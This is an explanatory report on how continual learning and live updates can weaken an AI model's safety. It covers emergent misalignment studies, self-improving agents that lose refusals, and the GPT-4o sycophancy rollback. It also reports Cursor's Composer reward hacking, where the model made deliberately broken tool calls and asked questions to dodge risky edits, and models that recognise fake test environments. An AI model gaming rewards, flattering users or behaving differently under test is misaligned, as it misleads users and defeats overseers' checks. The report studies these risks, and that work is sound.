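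To delete a memory fully, the system needs links from that memory to its source and to everything the memory later helped produce. It can then follow the links and delete or rewrite each item. For example, if a summary combined 40 facts, the system has to rewrite it from the other 39. The system must also avoid saving the deleted fact again, preferably by blocking the source message, since a list of forbidden facts would preserve the information the user wanted deleted.

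Rollback complicates this further, because the old copies that let an operator undo an attack still contain what users have since deleted. If a company restores Monday's memory to remove an attack that arrived on Tuesday, it also brings back everything its users deleted on Tuesday. It has to keep a list of deletions and reapply them after every restoration. It must also decide when to destroy the old copies. Destroying them after a week protects privacy, but if an attack goes unnoticed for a month, the company will have no clean copy to restore.

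## Safety risks of weights that change in use

A mistake trained into the weights is harder to remove than a false note in stored memory, and it may affect answers on unrelated subjects. Training can also make a model less safe even when the training material contains no mistakes.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as for help making a weapon. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that later fine-tuning could undo this training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety with as few as ten examples, and Luxi He and colleagues showed that even harmless datasets could weaken safety. The problem persists in newer models.

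In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 3,000 randomly chosen examples from Dolly, a public dataset of harmless instructions and answers. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

They also measured how much further the weights could move before the refusals failed. The test pushes the weights θ by a growing amount α in a random direction d and records the attack success rate S at each point:

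f(α) = S(θ + αd)

ShengYun Peng and colleagues introduced this test in 2024 and found that the rate stays low for small changes, then jumps abruptly. Fine-tuning on the harmless examples narrowed the safe range, and a score for its size fell from 78.5 to 57.0 for Qwen and from 67.7 to 52.8 for Llama. A model can therefore pass a safety test after one update and still be closer to the point where the next update breaks its refusals. The score is only a rough guide because the test moves the weights in random directions, while training moves them in particular ones.

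A system that keeps learning goes through many updates, so Bach and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on four subjects in a row: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the four stages and three runs.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
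| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model's answers | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA, adapters that avoid each other's directions | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Examples with moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The last method, which the paper introduces, drops examples with unusually high or low loss from each batch. It then calculates how strongly each remaining example would change the weights (the size of its gradient) and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median in size. The examples with the largest gradients did the most damage. Many were short-answer questions whose expected answers were much terser than the model's usual ones, and training on them moved the model back towards its behaviour before safety training.

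The results for elastic weight consolidation (EWC) show that a method designed to protect old skills may not protect refusals. On a second set of attacks, Llama complied 31.0% of the time with EWC, 27.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 5.0% with the selection method.

Selection added 51% to the computation, but task performance was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, or better. Selection could be less suitable for unfamiliar facts. A model's largest gradients often come from answers it would never have predicted, such as a newly invented drug code, so the filter might drop the examples needed to learn those facts. The rates also varied widely between stages and runs, and the models were updated only four times, which is far less than years of learning in a frontier model of greater size.

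### Narrow training and emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can also make a model behave badly in general. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about the flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. A version trained on secure code did not give such answers. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means behaving against the developer's intentions or human interests.

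Their best-known result was a misalignment rate of about 20% on eight questions, which they had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein ran a larger test in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), using 240 unfinished sentences, one of which began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun and shooting them.

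Schreiber and Goldstein had a second model score each completion from 0 to 10, then compared the versions trained on insecure code with those trained on secure code. The comparison separates emergent misalignment from the general loss of safety that any fine-tuning can cause. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Those two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were among the largest. DeepSeek's score fell by 3.1 points in one run and 4.4 in the other, and Qwen's by 1.0 and 1.2.

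The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned the task. In one run, DeepSeek had learned 93% of it by step 8 of 40 and was still as well aligned as the version trained on secure code. Across the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping training at the last safe point kept an average of 93% of the task performance, though one run kept only 75%.

This is encouraging for a developer who trains once and can choose when to stop, but a system that trains every night on similar work could continue past the safe point without anyone noticing. Its operator would also have trouble finding that point. Schreiber and Goldstein found it by comparing against a model trained on matching harmless data, and real conversations have no matching harmless version.

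Training on insecure code may also cause unusually little misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by James Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice and never after training on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% on 168 prompts outside the training subject for models trained on medical, financial and sports advice, respectively. In 67% of cases with medical data, Schreiber and Goldstein could prevent untruthful answers from spreading by stopping training early.

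Other follow-ups question how well researchers have measured the effect. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective training. They reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared when they controlled for answer length. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models trained on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour could behave very differently, so a safety check that reports only the overall rate might miss a change from flattery to deception, for example.

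### Agents that train themselves

In emergent misalignment experiments, researchers deliberately supply bad examples. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead examines whether agents become less safe when they improve themselves on ordinary tasks. The paper uses "misevolution" to mean any resulting harmful change to the agent's weights, memory, tools or workflow.

To study changes in the weights, the researchers tested models that others had already trained by three methods. In Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. AgentGen creates practice environments and planning tasks. SEAgent practises using a computer and concentrates on the steps where it recently failed. All the models trained with Absolute-Zero and AgentGen became less safe on the benchmarks. The researchers also ran Absolute-Zero themselves for 200 training steps, measuring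 safety every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually.

SEAgent became less safe after training in most of the risk categories tested. It carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked links to phishing websites that it had previously avoided.

The Absolute-Zero results are weaker evidence of lost safety training than the AgentGen results, because several of the Absolute-Zero models started from base versions that had never been trained as safe assistants. AgentGen started from a finished Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so filtering out dangerous text wouldn't have prevented the decline in safety.

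Shao and colleagues tried to repair one Absolute-Zero model with a short round of safety training. Its rate of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before Absolute-Zero training. They call this a lightweight fix, and more safety training might have worked better.

### How Cursor trains on its users' reactions

A company that learns from live use needs a signal of what went well, and the cheapest one is what users do next. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, has used this signal to retrain two models. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes the first, which suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion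 is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The training method needs examples from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version, collects users' reactions and trains again. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users accepted 30 of the old model's 100 suggestions, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79. The improvement comes almost entirely from making fewer unwanted suggestions. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, because a programmer may accept code with a flaw she hasn't noticed.

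The second model, Composer, is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor updates it as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. In a trial with live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

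Composer also found ways to earn a better reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken tool call. Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail the task, so that the failure wouldn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

A second hack was harder to recognise. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it began asking questions to avoid risky edits. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.2, which is lower than the reward for asking a question. Some of those questions would be useful, but Cursor's reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Staff noticed the fall and changed the reward.

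Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch, because real users, unlike a simulator, complain when a model cheats. But both hacks above made the product visibly worse, and users would be much slower to report a hack that pleased them. Cursor reports that reward hacking also arose when it trained Composer 2.5 on large numbers of artificial tasks. Learning to reward hack could also affect a model's other behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Mia Taylor and colleagues in which training on reward hacking led to emergent misalignment even when the training data contained no harmful content, although the effect was weak or absent in two smaller Qwen models.

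### The GPT-4o update and Tay

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the button data probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

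The update went through OpenAI's normal review. It did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. The user trial could not serve as an independent check for sycophancy, because it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that had helped cause the problem.

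By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with GPT-4o. It changed the model's written instructions that night, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours. GPT-4o wasn't learning continuously, so the case is more informative about feedback and testing than about live updates. But a model retrained every five hours could have had a dozen or more further updates between Friday and Monday.

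Microsoft's chatbot Tay, often cited as an earlier warning, shows the danger of letting strangers influence a public system, but it isn't good evidence about weight updates. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and abusive messages. Users had set out to provoke it, and they produced some of the worst posts by asking it to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not explain in detail how Tay learned, so it is unclear whether users' messages changed the model's weights, went into a store of phrases, or were copied back.

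### Why a bad lesson is hard to remove

Machine unlearning, a term Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced in 2015, means removing the influence of particular training data from a model. The sure way to do this is to retrain the model without the data. Subtracting the change the data originally caused doesn't work, because every later update built on that change.

Suppose a model has one weight, starting at 0, and each example moves it halfway to a target. A malicious example with a target of 8 moves it to 4, and a good example with a target of 2 then moves it to 3. Subtracting the 4 that the malicious example added leaves −1, whereas training on the good example alone would have given 1.

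Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues later proposed dividing the training data among several separate models, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. This is hard to apply to a large language model, because its developer wants a single set of weights to learn from all the data. Most methods for such models therefore only approximate deletion. The model is trained until it stops showing the unwanted knowledge or behaviour, but other prompts may still bring it out.

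Research on emergent misalignment has met the same difficulty. Schreiber and Goldstein used hostile prompts to test models whose training they had stopped early. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 held up about as well as the version trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully misaligned version, so stopping early had only hidden its misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Jan Dubiński and colleagues in which three remedies used in production reduced misalignment but left some that appeared only in certain contexts. Some of those contexts were harmless, so a user could trigger the misalignment by accident.

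Finding the source of a harmful change in the weights is also difficult, because the change may come from thousands of unremarkable conversations. If Cursor discovered on Friday that Composer had learned a bad lesson on Monday, it could restore the version from before that lesson, but it might have to discard about 20 later updates, including anything useful in them. Even then, the lesson could survive in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Alex Cloud and colleagues showing that misalignment can pass to a second model trained on the first one's outputs.

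A private adapter would at least confine a bad lesson to one customer, but the provider would have many more versions to test.

### Alignment research and frozen weights

Even accurate lessons can change how a model applies its values. Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) gives the example of a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. The child may have cared about animals all along, but the new belief changes what that concern requires. Similarly, an AI system trained to be helpful and honest towards people might conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people, and so apply the same values very differently.

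An agent that remembers how it solved a problem might also remember how it avoided being noticed. According to Herd, developers would ideally prevent such learning but will find it hard to separate from the learning that makes an agent useful. If an agent reflects on its beliefs for long enough, they may also become more consistent, for better or worse, and the result is hard to predict, according to Herd.

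*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that developers teach a model to refuse deception or harm using the concepts it has at the time. If later learning changes what the model treats as deception, it may no longer refuse a request that it used to refuse reliably.

Testing the model again after each update may not solve this. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sets out the hypothesis that enough successive changes can make a system misaligned, even if developers select each change for good behaviour, if their tests are fixed and unreliable. For example, if a test can detect deception in conversation but not in code, developers will discard the versions that lie in conversation and keep any that deceive only in code. The post's author doesn't think this will always happen.

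These arguments mostly concern systems more capable than today's. The experiments above show that weight updates can damage safety behaviour, but they don't show a model revising its idea of a person over months of work. Herd has suggested testing for such changes now by letting simple agents form new beliefs in text-based simulations.

### Would notes be safer?

Supporters of weight updates can reply that an agent with frozen weights may change in the same ways. Herd's argument covers stored notes as well as fine-tuning. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* warns that an AI that schemes only occasionally at first could become consistently deceptive through its long-term memory. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study by Nikita Afonin and colleagues in which harmful medical or security examples in the prompt made 2% to 17% of answers misaligned,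 without any change to the weights.

Misevolution also happened through memory, without any change to the weights. Shao and colleagues gave a 480-billion-parameter Qwen coding model strategies it had summarised from its own work on ordinary software problems. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the model to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the rate only to 66.9%.

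In a simulated customer service job, another agent remained safe for 50 rounds and then suddenly got worse. The researchers found in the logs that it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. Learning from thumbs-up buttons has the same problem, but here the researchers could identify the incident that caused it. They could also remove the memory, and without any memory the models they tested gave no unsafe answers in a related set of 40 cases.

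*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) nevertheless calls changes to the model itself the most consequential and risk-prone form of self-improvement. Shao and colleagues used different models and tests for weights than for memory, so their results can't confirm that ranking.

### Testing, reversing and correcting updates

A company can also test each update before release and undo the bad ones, as Cursor does with Composer. OpenAI showed that rollback works at ChatGPT's scale when it restored GPT-4o. But OpenAI's tests had failed to catch the update it later undid, and a company that releases every few hours gives weak tests many more chances to fail.

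Some models may also behave differently in tests. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, said a model can sometimes tell whether its environment is fake and will try tricks there to get a better reward. He was talking about training, but the same ability could make a release test less reliable.

The most optimistic reply is that a model that can learn can also be corrected. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter safety filter that screens for harmful content and is updated after release. Such filters usually stay fixed, while people find new ways around them within days. When someone confirms a failure, software agents write pairs of training examples that target it, adjust the mix of examples to counter the filter's typical mistakes, and choose how to retrain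 the filter. Over six rounds in production, the filter adapted to each new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. The manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours.

This supports fast correction for a small model that has one job and whose failures people can confirm. It is less clear that the method would work on a general assistant, because a correction could disturb other behaviour and a failure such as sycophancy may go unreported.

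### Tested and proposed safeguards

Besides early stopping and choosing examples by their gradients, researchers have tested several ways to prevent or detect emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein ran the first test in the table and summarise the others.

| Safeguard | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Much smaller training steps | Removed 76.5% of GPT-4o's misalignment and kept 97.7% of its task performance | Some misalignment remained |
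| Inoculation prompting, in which training prompts openly ask for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally | Cut misalignment in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20% to 3% | Targeted prompts could bring it back |
| Blocking unwanted concepts inside the model during training | Cut misalignment about tenfold in two models | People must interpret each model's internal features |
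| Comparing weight changes with a known misaligned direction | Detected the problem during training without testing behaviour | Evidence only from 7-billion-parameter models |

Inoculation can also backfire. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites tests by Nevan Wichers and colleagues in which inoculation made two of six models more willing to carry out explicit requests for the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Those tests covered settings other than emergent misalignment.

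A developer might also be able to predict misalignment before it occurs. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Nobody has yet shown that this method can warn of misalignment in a model that learns from live use.

Other safeguards are still proposals. Herd suggests reviewing what an agent is about to learn, to catch beliefs that could change its behaviour. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* expects more emphasis on monitoring models in use, investigating failures and limiting what live learning may change. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and block a release over behavioural problems even when the measurements look good. These checks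 are practical for a few major updates a year, but a company that releases several updates a day would have to automate most of them, including the kind of human judgement that came closest to catching the problem in GPT-4o.
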